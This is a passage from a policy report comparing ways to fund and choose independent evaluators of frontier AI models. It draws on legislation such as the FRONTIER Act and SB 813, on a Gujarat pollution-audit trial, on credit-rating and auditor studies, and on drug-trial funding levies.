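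AI developers would probably find it easier than brokerages do to restrain their examiner. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, whereas only a handful of companies would pay for the AI body, and any of them could leave during the voluntary stage. In the earlier example of three contributing developers, the largest could halve the budget by withdrawing. Rivalry would counter this pressure, because each developer would like its competitors to face strict tests, but all of them would gain from easier tests for everyone.

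The federal overseer might also know less about AI than the SEC knows about brokerages. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but Kahn reports that its director resigned in July after about three months, when the centre appeared to be losing influence within the administration. An overseer without stable leadership or much influence would struggle to challenge the technical judgement of a much richer industry body.

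Industry influence could also make the tests too hard on newcomers. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier threshold, so the effect on newcomers depends largely on how quickly that threshold rises. Tech Trenches cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training becomes about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that costs $100 million to reach today would cost about $11 million in two years. If the body were slow to raise its threshold, it would soon be testing much smaller firms, for which a compliance team and a 30-day wait are a heavier burden.

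### Who controls the pooled money

A compulsory standards body and a levy would both pool developers' money, and under either, a developer would owe the same amount whether its report was harsh or mild. Under a levy, developers control neither the size of the charge nor the choice of evaluators, whereas an organisation like FINRA proposes its own fees, writes its own standards and conducts its own examinations, with the paying firms represented on its board. If the industry held four of nine seats, it would need to persuade only one independent member to block a larger budget.

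A standards body's permanent staff would see every frontier model and could apply what they learned from one to the next, while a commissioning body would have to gather that knowledge from several contractors. A standards body could also start before Congress acted, as SAFA's founders intend. But making its fees compulsory would require a law, and the American constitution limits a private body's power to set such charges.

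Nguyen and colleagues would have the industry pay for only part of the work. Money from outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested". Developers would fund shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public interest would carry out the evaluations. Developers would also promise several years of funding and access to their models, including those they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. But these promises would depend on agreements, and without a law requiring them, a developer could refuse to sign or renew.

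## The case for direct payment under licence, and the case for public money

Developers could keep choosing and paying their evaluators if the government licensed only those fit to do the work. An evaluator that was too lenient could lose its licence. A new California law and a bill in Congress both leave payment to the developer in this way. Others would instead keep industry money out of the most sensitive parts of evaluation and have governments or public-interest institutions do the testing.

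### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic make the most developed case for licensed private evaluators in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). The paper starts from two failings in how governments now approach AI. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn their aims into technical requirements quickly enough. Industry bodies can write those requirements, but they then decide questions of value that elected governments ought to decide, such as how much danger to accept for a given benefit.

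Hadfield and Clark propose that the government set the outcome and leave the method to private regulators. The outcome might be a number, such as how often a bank approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents among self-driving cars. The government would license private regulators that could show their methods achieve the outcome, and would audit them afterwards. Companies would have to hire a licensed regulator, but they could choose which one.

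The main argument for this arrangement is that competition rewards better methods. A private regulator might build software that continually samples a bank's transactions and checks how its AI systems handled them. If that software were cheaper or less disruptive than sending inspectors, the regulator would win customers, so it has a reason to invest. Hadfield and Clark consider such technology essential and doubt that the public sector will build it. The commissioning body in a levy scheme could also pay for research into methods, but it would have to guess in advance which methods were worth funding.

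Direct payment also scales with the amount of work. If developers release twice as many models next year, they must buy more evaluation, whereas a fund with a fixed budget could pay for less testing of each model. A private regulator could also work in many countries under a separate licence from each, so no government would need to build its own team.

### Private governance

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, also wants private bodies to compete, but he would let developers decide whether to take part. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. In return, certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards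 and ways of checking compliance.

Ball argues against a central regulator largely because AI develops so quickly. He estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by about 400 percent a year. Because computing is also getting cheaper, he expects an ability that is expensive today to cost a tenth as much within about 12 months. Developers also adjust their models almost weekly, so a pre-release test soon goes out of date. He therefore favours oversight of the whole firm, including its research practices and the models it uses internally.

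Continuous oversight of a developer makes sense on technical grounds, but it worsens the conflict of interest that direct payment creates. An evaluator that expects five more years of fees from a developer has much more to lose by offending it than one hired for a single test.

The non-profit Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, has turned his idea into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents the scheme's advantage as having different organisations build the model, test it and set the standard, but it does not list paying for the tests as a separate role.

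Ball argues that a voluntary scheme has to compete with the status quo, and that this competition protects developers from a slow or unreasonable private body. It protects the public less, because a developer that finds its certifier too strict can leave and face lawsuits without the scheme's legal protection. How much it loses by leaving depends on how often courts would otherwise hold developers liable for what their users do. If such cases rarely succeed, the protection is worth little, and few developers will accept strict oversight to get it.

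### Is losing a licence enough of a threat?

The Institute for Law and AI's essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that an insurer that judged a developer's risks too leniently would lose its own capital.

The argument for direct payment is that a licensed evaluator would lose more by being caught going easy on a client than by offending that client. The earlier calculation for ARI's plan showed that the threat of losing the licence is strongest when the evaluator has many clients. If one evaluator served six developers on the same terms, a one-in-eighteen chance of losing its licence would cancel the gain from leniency.

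If three evaluators shared the work, with two clients each, the regulator would have to catch one lenient report in six. With six evaluators, it would have to catch one in three. Competition should improve methods, but it also weakens the threat of losing a licence, at least while there are so few developers to share. An evaluator with other licensed business, such as checking banks' AI systems, would have more to lose, so the threat is stronger under Hadfield and Clark's plan for a market covering many industries than it would be in a market for frontier developers alone.

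Leniency is also harder to detect for frontier models than in most of Hadfield and Clark's examples. Fraudulent payments and car accidents happen often enough that a government could compare their rates among the customers of different private regulators and soon see which regulator was lax. A catastrophe caused by AI might not happen for years, even if every evaluator were careless.

The government would have to check the evaluators' work more directly. It could give several of them the same model with a hidden fault and see which ones found it. That would be a good test, but designing the fault would require officials who understood frontier models well enough, and the shortage of such officials is a large part of the case for using private evaluators. Hadfield and Clark themselves don't expect regulatory markets to work in all circumstances.

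### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, is the most detailed plan in Congress for licensed evaluators. It provides for two kinds of outside assessor and treats their pay differently.

The bill would require large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. It defines these developers as companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over the past 36 months. They could pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the audit's findings, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other.

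Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to "retain" a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough, a harder question than whether the developer had followed them. The standard is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO would report at least every six months and also cover models the developer uses only internally.

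The developer would choose its IVO from those with a licence. The bill doesn't specify who pays the IVO or how much, and it doesn't repeat the ban on pay that depends on results. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing sources of income, and could license only applicants that had shown their independence from the AI industry. Since developers are meant to hire IVOs, taking their fees presumably would not by itself disqualify an IVO, but the Under Secretary would have to decide when one depended too heavily on those fees.

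The bill is stronger on the parts of the conflict that don't involve money:

- Developers would have to give IVOs timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, or face penalties of up to $1 million a day.
- An IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, so the developer could not bury it or negotiate changes beforehand.
- The Under Secretary could order further assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings. The bill names no payer for these.

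The rules for revoking a licence also give IVOs a reason to be frank. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. A harsh report would therefore help the IVO keep its licence later, which partly offsets the risk of losing the client. The threat of revocation is important because the bill shields IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

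Congress would also get a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office, its auditing agency, on whether IVOs were independent of the industry and what threatened that independence. This is a sensible precaution, but the reports would come after developers and IVOs had established their relationships.

The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them. The fee would not pay for IVOs or for the office that licenses them. The bill could also block states from adopting a fuller levy, because it would bar them from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws this clause targets. If Congress passed the bill, New York probably could not require developers to admit evaluators paid from a state fund.

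### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic has suggested stronger financial safeguards than its own draft legislation reportedly contains. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, recommended government money or pooled funding to keep evaluators "financially independent of any given developer". To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, it suggested that a government agency rate evaluators and that highly rated ones be assigned to developers at random, particularly when the stakes were high.

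In October Anthropic was circulating a draft bill among members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report that the bill would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department and would let developers pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the June framework, but the press accounts mention neither a pooled fund nor random assignment. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

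The law firm Baker Botts described it on 5 November as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals (its note is titled Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)). Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

### California's voluntary scheme

The official text of California's SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), shows that Governor Gavin Newsom approved the bill on 9 September 2026 and that it became Chapter 179 of the year's statutes. LawAI, however, wrote that the bill, which would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited organisation's standards, had failed. The signed version has no such protection. If somebody sues a developer, an audit under the law's standards counts as relevant evidence but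 does not decide the case.

The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs. An IVO may accept payment at "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the results. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, including for conflicts of interest.

No developer has to hire an IVO, so an evaluator that lost its designation would lose only the business developers had chosen to give it. California has adopted Ball's voluntary approach without the protection from lawsuits meant to persuade developers to join. LawAI reports that Connecticut, by contrast, has created a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certification would help a company in court without shielding it entirely.

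| Measure | Must developers hire an evaluator? | Who chooses? | Rule on pay | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Yes, if large | The developer | Cannot depend on results | Introduced in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Yes, if very large | The developer, among licensed IVOs | None in the bill; conflict rules to follow | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Yes | Not reported | Cannot depend on results | Private draft |
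| SB 813 | No | The developer | Market rates; cannot depend on results | Signed in September 2026 |

A ban on pay that depends on results is the most common safeguard in these measures, but it doesn't address an evaluator's hope of being hired again. The FRONTIER Act at least adds deterrents that might outweigh that hope. SB 813 leaves most of its deterrents to rules that the agency has not yet written.

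### Public money

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, would completely bar industry money from only one task, defining "safe" and "tested". This is the right place to be strictest, because a lenient definition would lead even an honest evaluator to pass every developer's models, while a lenient evaluator misjudges only one developer's.

They accept industry money for shared testing tools, which companies could fund through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Common tools would let evaluators compare their results. Companies could still gain some influence, since a developer that helped build the testing software would know what it could and couldn't detect. That seems a smaller danger than letting developers decide what counts as a pass, especially if evaluators can add their own tests.

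Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing an institution such as RAND, which has decades of experience with classified research, with a civil-rights organisation such as the Center for Democracy & Technology to carry out the evaluations. A body that saw every company's unreleased models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be national secrets. They also expect allied governments to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as a judge of international standards. These are good reasons to prefer evaluators with a public purpose, but they don't settle who should pay those evaluators, and Nguyen and colleagues leave that open.

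A government could go further and employ the evaluators itself, as Britain does. Anthropic's framework says that an agency would ideally be able to do all the work itself and might eventually replace private evaluators. This may also be quicker than creating a market, because there are only a handful of frontier developers to examine. The FRONTIER Act allows 180 days for writing the licensing rules, and then gives very large developers up to a year from the licensing of the first suitable IVO to hire one. Even if that IVO were licensed on the day the rules were ready, a developer could wait about 18 months after the law passed before hiring one. An agency that already tests models could begin much sooner if the law gave it access.

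Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer has not provided enough information, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole union. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work and may demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 92 does not require the developer to pay for the evaluation, so the Commission pays the experts unless another rule shifts the cost.

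Public funding brings back the risk of political pressure, particularly if politicians want a mild report on a model they consider important to national security. Taxpayers also pay for the evaluation, unless the government tests the models itself and recovers the cost from developers through a levy. Since industry money can fund public evaluation, the harder disagreement is over who controls the money.

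### What the disagreement depends on

Four questions divide these positions from one another and from the case for a levy.

- Do assessors report differently when the firm they assess no longer pays them? Credit ratings offer some evidence on this. A levy is hard to justify unless the difference is substantial, whereas supporters of licensing can accept some bias if the threat of losing a licence corrects it.
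- Does compulsion matter? Hadfield and Clark would oblige companies to buy oversight, while Ball would reward them for accepting it. If companies keep supporting a voluntary scheme after it has treated them harshly, a pooled fund may not need a law behind it.
- Does the industry's influence return through the fund? Developers that cannot choose an evaluator may still lobby over the fund's budget and the people who run it. If they usually succeed, a levy would add an expensive intermediary without making evaluators much more independent.
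- Can a government set the charge sensibly, defend it in court and keep the money for its purpose? Direct payment mostly avoids these problems because developers and evaluators agree on a price, and general taxation avoids a special charge altogether. A levy could therefore produce the most honest reports and still fail on practical grounds.

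## Whether assessors report differently when the assessed firm no longer pays them

The best evidence that assessors become more truthful when the firm they assess stops choosing and paying them comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial there, which Raji and colleagues cited in support of a common pool. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to change how auditors were chosen, paid and checked. Auditors reported far more truthfully, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. But because several rules changed together, the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the pooled money.

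### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants discussed here, mostly textile factories, each hire and pay a private audit firm. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the regulator.

The old rules included much of what supporters of licensing propose for AI evaluators. The regulator certified audit teams, renewed their certificates every two years, and could withdraw them from auditors who filed inaccurate reports. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator did little to check the auditors' work. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile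 plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to undergo this kind of audit. Duflo and colleagues left 240 randomly selected plants under the old rules, as a control group, and made four changes for the other 233:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
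- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Control plants reported paying 24,000 on average.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

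The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the plants paid no levy. The experiment therefore tested how to spend a pooled fund, but it provides no evidence about how an industry would react to paying into one.

### What the auditors reported

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of control plants. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with independent readings under both sets of rules.

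The clearest example is suspended particulate matter, the fine solid material in chimney smoke. Auditors of control plants reported that 93 percent were within the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59 percent were over it. The auditors' figures also clustered just under the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

| Result | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
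| Auditors' particulate readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over the colleges' readings, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The last row gives the main result. Under the old rules, the colleges found about 56 of every 100 readings within the limit, but auditors reported about 85 of every 100 within it. The new rules removed roughly four-fifths of that gap, although some false reporting remained.

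Part of the original gap could have arisen even if auditors reported honestly. They arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly that day and let pollution rise again before the colleges arrived. This does not explain why so many readings fell just under the limit. It also does not explain why the gap shrank so much under the new rules, since plants under those rules also knew when their auditor was coming.

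The new rules might also have attracted better auditors. Duflo and colleagues could test for this because some audit firms, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, worked under both sets of rules at once. A given firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. This is good evidence that the same people report differently when their incentives change. A stricter comparison, which measured each firm's readings against those of the colleges, found a difference in the same direction, but the result was less certain because the sample was much smaller.

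About 30 percent of plants submitted no audit in a typical year, even though the regulator could close them for it. The new rules made auditors more honest about the plants that took part but did not significantly change the share that submitted no audit. A levy would have the same weakness if developers could refuse access to their models.

### Why pooled pay cannot take all the credit

Duflo and colleagues did not have enough plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditor, they would look for a lenient one even if a central pool paid the fee. An auditor whose work nobody checked could accept a bribe from the plant, or pocket the fee without taking any readings.

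The higher fee also mattered, mainly because it made honest work affordable. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had been taking no readings would spend about 26,000 rupees more to do the job properly, while the average fee rose by only 21,000, so the average auditor made slightly less profit from honest work under the new rules than from inventing figures under the old ones. A central fund that set its fees too low might get independent evaluators who could not afford to test a model thoroughly.

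The timing of the bonuses gives some evidence of their separate effect. During the first year, auditors' readings at plants under the new rules gradually fell, probably because the plants were reducing their emissions. When the bonuses began, the readings jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary) compared with the control group, which suggests that paying for accuracy made auditors more truthful still. Reports had already improved in the first year, so the other changes had an effect without the bonuses. But the bonuses began for every auditor in the scheme at once, so anything else that changed for those plants at the start of the second year could have contributed to the jump.

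One finding supports the case for licensing. Audit firms that had recently had a client's readings checked became more accurate at control plants, which still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that inspection can make auditors more honest even when the plants they audit pay them, and that Gujarat's old system might have worked better if the regulator had enforced it.

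### How the plants responded

Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups roughly six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of this difference, which fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings. They preferred the larger figure because those plants also had a history of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

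The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the plants that had exceeded the limits by the most. These plants were the most likely to face severe penalties after an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where they found less than 1.5 times the limit.

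The regulator approved the reforms in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the study. The permanent rules include random assignment, a fixed fee and repeat checks by academic auditors. According to a grant report on Grantome, a database of research funding, the state also introduced central payment for all these audits. The state's adoption of the reforms shows that a government can run such a scheme, but the evidence that it makes auditors more truthful still comes from two years of data. Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect might fade if the people repeating the readings began colluding with the auditors.

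The blogger gulzar05 (2015) questioned whether anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better than those the polluters choose and pay. He called the old system a "straw-man" and noted that some Indian states already assigned independent auditors at random to small public works such as school buildings. His criticism is a good reason not to expect an equally large effect elsewhere, though the finding that incentives matter still stands. When auditors sell reports for less than the cost of the measurements, almost any serious reform will help. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results on anything like that scale.

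### Laboratory experiments on who chooses

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of who chooses the auditor, which in Gujarat changed together with fees and checks. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, varied who had the power to hire and fire an auditor and directly measured how often auditors violated their independence. Violations were less common when investors, rather than managers, held that power.

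The result supports taking the choice of evaluator away from developers, but investors are an imperfect stand-in for a body that commissions evaluations. Investors who believe a false report may lose money, so they have a personal reason to want an honest auditor. Officials who spend a levy would not be personally harmed in the same way if an evaluator missed a danger. Participants in a laboratory experiment also lack the long working relationships and career prospects that can influence a real evaluator.

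Changing the formal rules may achieve little if managers keep their influence informally. *The Impact of the Auditor Selection Process and Audit Committee Appointment Power* (2018) raises this concern about requiring companies to rotate their auditors and put audits out to tender. It examines how selection rules affect investment recommendations, so it is more relevant to whether outsiders trust an auditor than to whether the auditor deserves that trust.

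### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2021) lists payment by bond issuers as one possible reason why ratings were too favourable before the 2008 financial crisis. It says issuers of structured products (securities built from pools of loans such as mortgages) may also have shopped around for the best rating.

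Strobl and Xia (2011), summarised by Duflo and colleagues, compared the ratings that two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Comparing two agencies cannot completely separate the effect of payment from differences in method. But a difference in method alone would not obviously grow with the amount of business at stake, so the pattern is reasonable evidence that fees influence ratings.

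Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged a type of structured product more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The difference between the teams' judgements also predicted later downgrades. The same issuers were paying the agency in both cases, so the study is more about pressure within the firm than the source of its income. It suggests that an evaluator could gain some independence by separating the staff who test models from those who negotiate contracts.

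The rating agencies' record also casts doubt on the idea that a few large evaluators would protect their reputations. The three largest agencies earn 91 percent of the industry's revenue, and each has many clients. In the earlier calculation for licensed AI evaluators, having many clients strengthened the threat of losing a licence. The rating agencies had a great deal to lose, but that deters misconduct only if they expect a regulator to catch them and act.

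### The Franken amendment

After the crisis, Congress considered taking the choice of rating agency away from issuers of structured products. A provision of the 2010 Dodd–Frank Act, known as the Franken amendment, ordered the SEC to study a system in which a public or private utility, or a self-regulatory organisation, would assign agencies to rate these products. According to the law firm Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, the SEC then had to introduce such a system unless it decided that an alternative would better serve the public interest and protect investors.

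The amendment would have stopped issuers from choosing their own rating agencies, but it left other ways of paying the agencies for the study to examine separately. According to A-Team Insight, a trade publication, the SEC also had to consider how to measure the accuracy of ratings. A body that assigns work needs such a measure if it wants to reward good assessors or drop bad ones.

SEC staff delivered the SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) that December, about five months late. Orrick, another law firm, lists the three options they weighed:

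- an assignment system;
- changes to an existing programme that encourages agencies to publish ratings no issuer has ordered;
- different ways of paying agencies to encourage accuracy.

The staff recommended a roundtable as the next step, without choosing between these options. The SEC's commissioners expressed no view on the study's findings. The SEC held its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* on 14 May 2013, with a panel on each of the three subjects, but no assignment system followed.

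The SEC could let the plan lapse because the amendment allowed it to choose an alternative and required it to write rules only as it judged necessary or appropriate. Nobody tried the plan, so its failure is poor evidence against assigning assessors. But it does suggest that a law creating an AI evaluation fund should set a firm starting date, because a regulator allowed to keep studying a difficult reform may never begin it.

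### Paying AI auditors by results

Removing the developer's influence does not by itself give an evaluator a reason to do thorough work. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) studies this problem with evolutionary game theory, a kind of mathematical modelling in which participants gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most. The model has 50 auditors, 50 AI companies and a government that pays the auditors but cannot tell in advance which ones are good.

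Each auditor decides whether to invest in high-quality testing. A careful auditor has a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe company but loses 1 unit without government support. A careless auditor catches no unsafe companies and breaks even. AI companies race to bring a new ability to market. A company that neglects safety moves faster but risks a disaster, and it has to slow down if an auditor catches it.

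The companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide how to behave. They may always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when their auditor is careful. The third strategy explains why some sensible-looking payments fail. The table shows what auditors earn when companies follow that strategy and the government offers 1.2 units.

| Payment rule | Careful auditor earns | Careless auditor earns |
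|---|---|---|
| Flat payment to every auditor | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bounty for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| Payment that the government takes back if the auditor misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat payment rewards careful and careless auditors equally, so careless auditors stay ahead because their costs are lower. A bounty for catching unsafe companies doesn't help careful auditors either, because companies behave safely around them and leave them nothing to catch. Under the third rule, which Bova et al. call a "vigilant incentive", auditors keep their payment unless they miss an unsafe company, so careful auditors are rewarded for deterring unsafe behaviour.

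The payment has to be large enough to cover the extra cost of careful work. If g is the payment, r<sub>H</sub> and r<sub>L</sub> are the profits of careful and careless auditors without it, and p<sub>L</sub> is the careless auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company, the condition is:

g > (r<sub>L</sub> − r<sub>H</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>L</sub><sup>2</sup>)

The squared term is the chance that a careless auditor catches both of two competing unsafe companies and so keeps its payment. With the values in the table, g must be greater than 1. If careless auditors could catch half the unsafe companies, g would have to be greater than about 1.33. Careless work would then be harder to tell from careful work, and the threat of taking the money back would be weaker.

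Even the third rule does not keep every auditor careful. When all companies behave safely, a careless auditor misses nothing, keeps the payment and earns more than a careful one. Auditing standards then fall, and unsafe companies can return. If companies are unsafe no matter who audits them, a careful auditor keeps the payment only when it catches both competitors, which happens 36 percent of the time. On average it loses about 0.57 units, so the rule works better as a deterrent than as a reward for exposing a determined offender. A much larger payment would prevent that loss, but it could also sustain strict audits where the danger is too small to justify slowing companies down.

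If a levy pays every evaluator a flat fee, evaluators no longer have a reason to please the developer, but they still have a reason to save money on testing. The Gujarat experiment avoided this by repeating auditors' readings and later by paying auditors for accuracy. The FRONTIER Act's rule for revoking licences resembles the vigilant incentive, because an evaluator loses future business if it misses a serious weakness.

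The model is much less helpful on where the money should come from, because Bova et al. assume that the government pays and leave open whether taxpayers, AI companies or users should bear the cost. The benefits also weakened with ten AI companies instead of 50, and there are fewer frontier developers than that. The model assumes that auditors never accuse a safe company by mistake. A real evaluator that lost money only for missing dangers would have a reason to exaggerate doubtful findings, so a fund would need to penalise false alarms as well.

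### From chimneys to AI models

The Gujarat experiment depended on a second team repeating the same reading at the same chimney. Repeat checks also work for some AI evaluations, such as a fixed set of hacking tasks, if the second team receives the same version of the model and the same computing budget. They work less well for an open-ended search for dangerous behaviour. If two evaluators search separately and only one finds a problem, the other may have been careless or unlucky.

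Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract from Rahman (2012) that suits this second kind of evaluation better. Whoever commissions the work randomly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. In AI, this would be the hidden-fault test suggested earlier for licensed evaluators. It would show only whether they can find the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

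Random assignment would also be harder to arrange. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, all certified to do roughly the same job. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model for deception or for help with biological weapons, and each needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. Longer assignments would make better use of scarce experts but also give them more time to become close to the developer.

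A levy would probably improve reporting less for AI than it did in Gujarat, because evaluators such as METR already refuse payment from developers and none appears to be selling reports below the cost of testing. It could still be worthwhile, because outsiders can check very little of an open-ended search, so the report's reliability depends heavily on the evaluator's incentives.

More honest reports would protect the public only if developers had to respond to them. Gujarat's dirtiest plants reduced their pollution under a regulator that could cut off their electricity. A developer that receives a harsh report can still release its model unless a law, customer or insurer gives it a reason to wait.

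## Levies on drug companies that pay for independent clinical research

Since 2003, Italian law has required drug companies to fund clinical research that they do not control. They pay 5% of their promotional spending, and the national medicines regulator chooses the studies. In the United States, health insurers and employers pay a comparable charge for clinical research. Both schemes make an industry pay, unlike the Gujarat trial of environmental audits.

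### The problem with company-sponsored trials

A company that sponsors a trial of its own drug pays for evidence about a product it wants to sell. Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, examined 75 papers on whether such trials produce different results in its 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. Each paper compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

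| Outcome | Likelihood in company-sponsored studies, relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independently sponsored trials favoured the drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored trials did. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions. The figure for harms is too uncertain to be very useful. The reviewers could not combine another 19 papers on the size of the reported benefits because the papers differed too much.

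The usual checks on a trial's quality do not explain the pattern. Cochrane found no difference in how the two groups of studies allocated patients to treatments or followed them up, and company-sponsored studies were better at concealing who had received which treatment. The reviewers listed other ways a sponsor can influence a result, including the framing of the question, the design, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions (Medical Xpress, 2017). A company could, for example, run a flawless trial that compares its drug with a weak rival. A fund that paid for trials but let companies choose the questions would still allow this.

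The association does not prove that sponsorship causes the favourable results. Companies may fund drugs that already look likely to succeed, while public funders support more doubtful ones, and the gap would then appear even if everybody reported honestly. Cochrane concludes that company sponsorship "leads to" more favourable findings, but the comparison cannot support that claim because sponsors were not assigned at random. The last row of the table is harder to explain innocently, because choosing better drugs would not make a study's conclusions disagree with its own results. Only six papers examined this, however.

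*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Doctors may cite successful trials more often, which would raise both figures.

### Italy's charge on drug promotion

Article 48 of the Italian law, reproduced in Ministero della Salute's *Legge 326 del 2003* (2003), requires each drug company to report its promotional spending for the previous year by 30 April. By the same date, the company must pay 5% of that spending, excluding the cost of its promotional staff. The money goes into a fund at the Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA), which the same article created.

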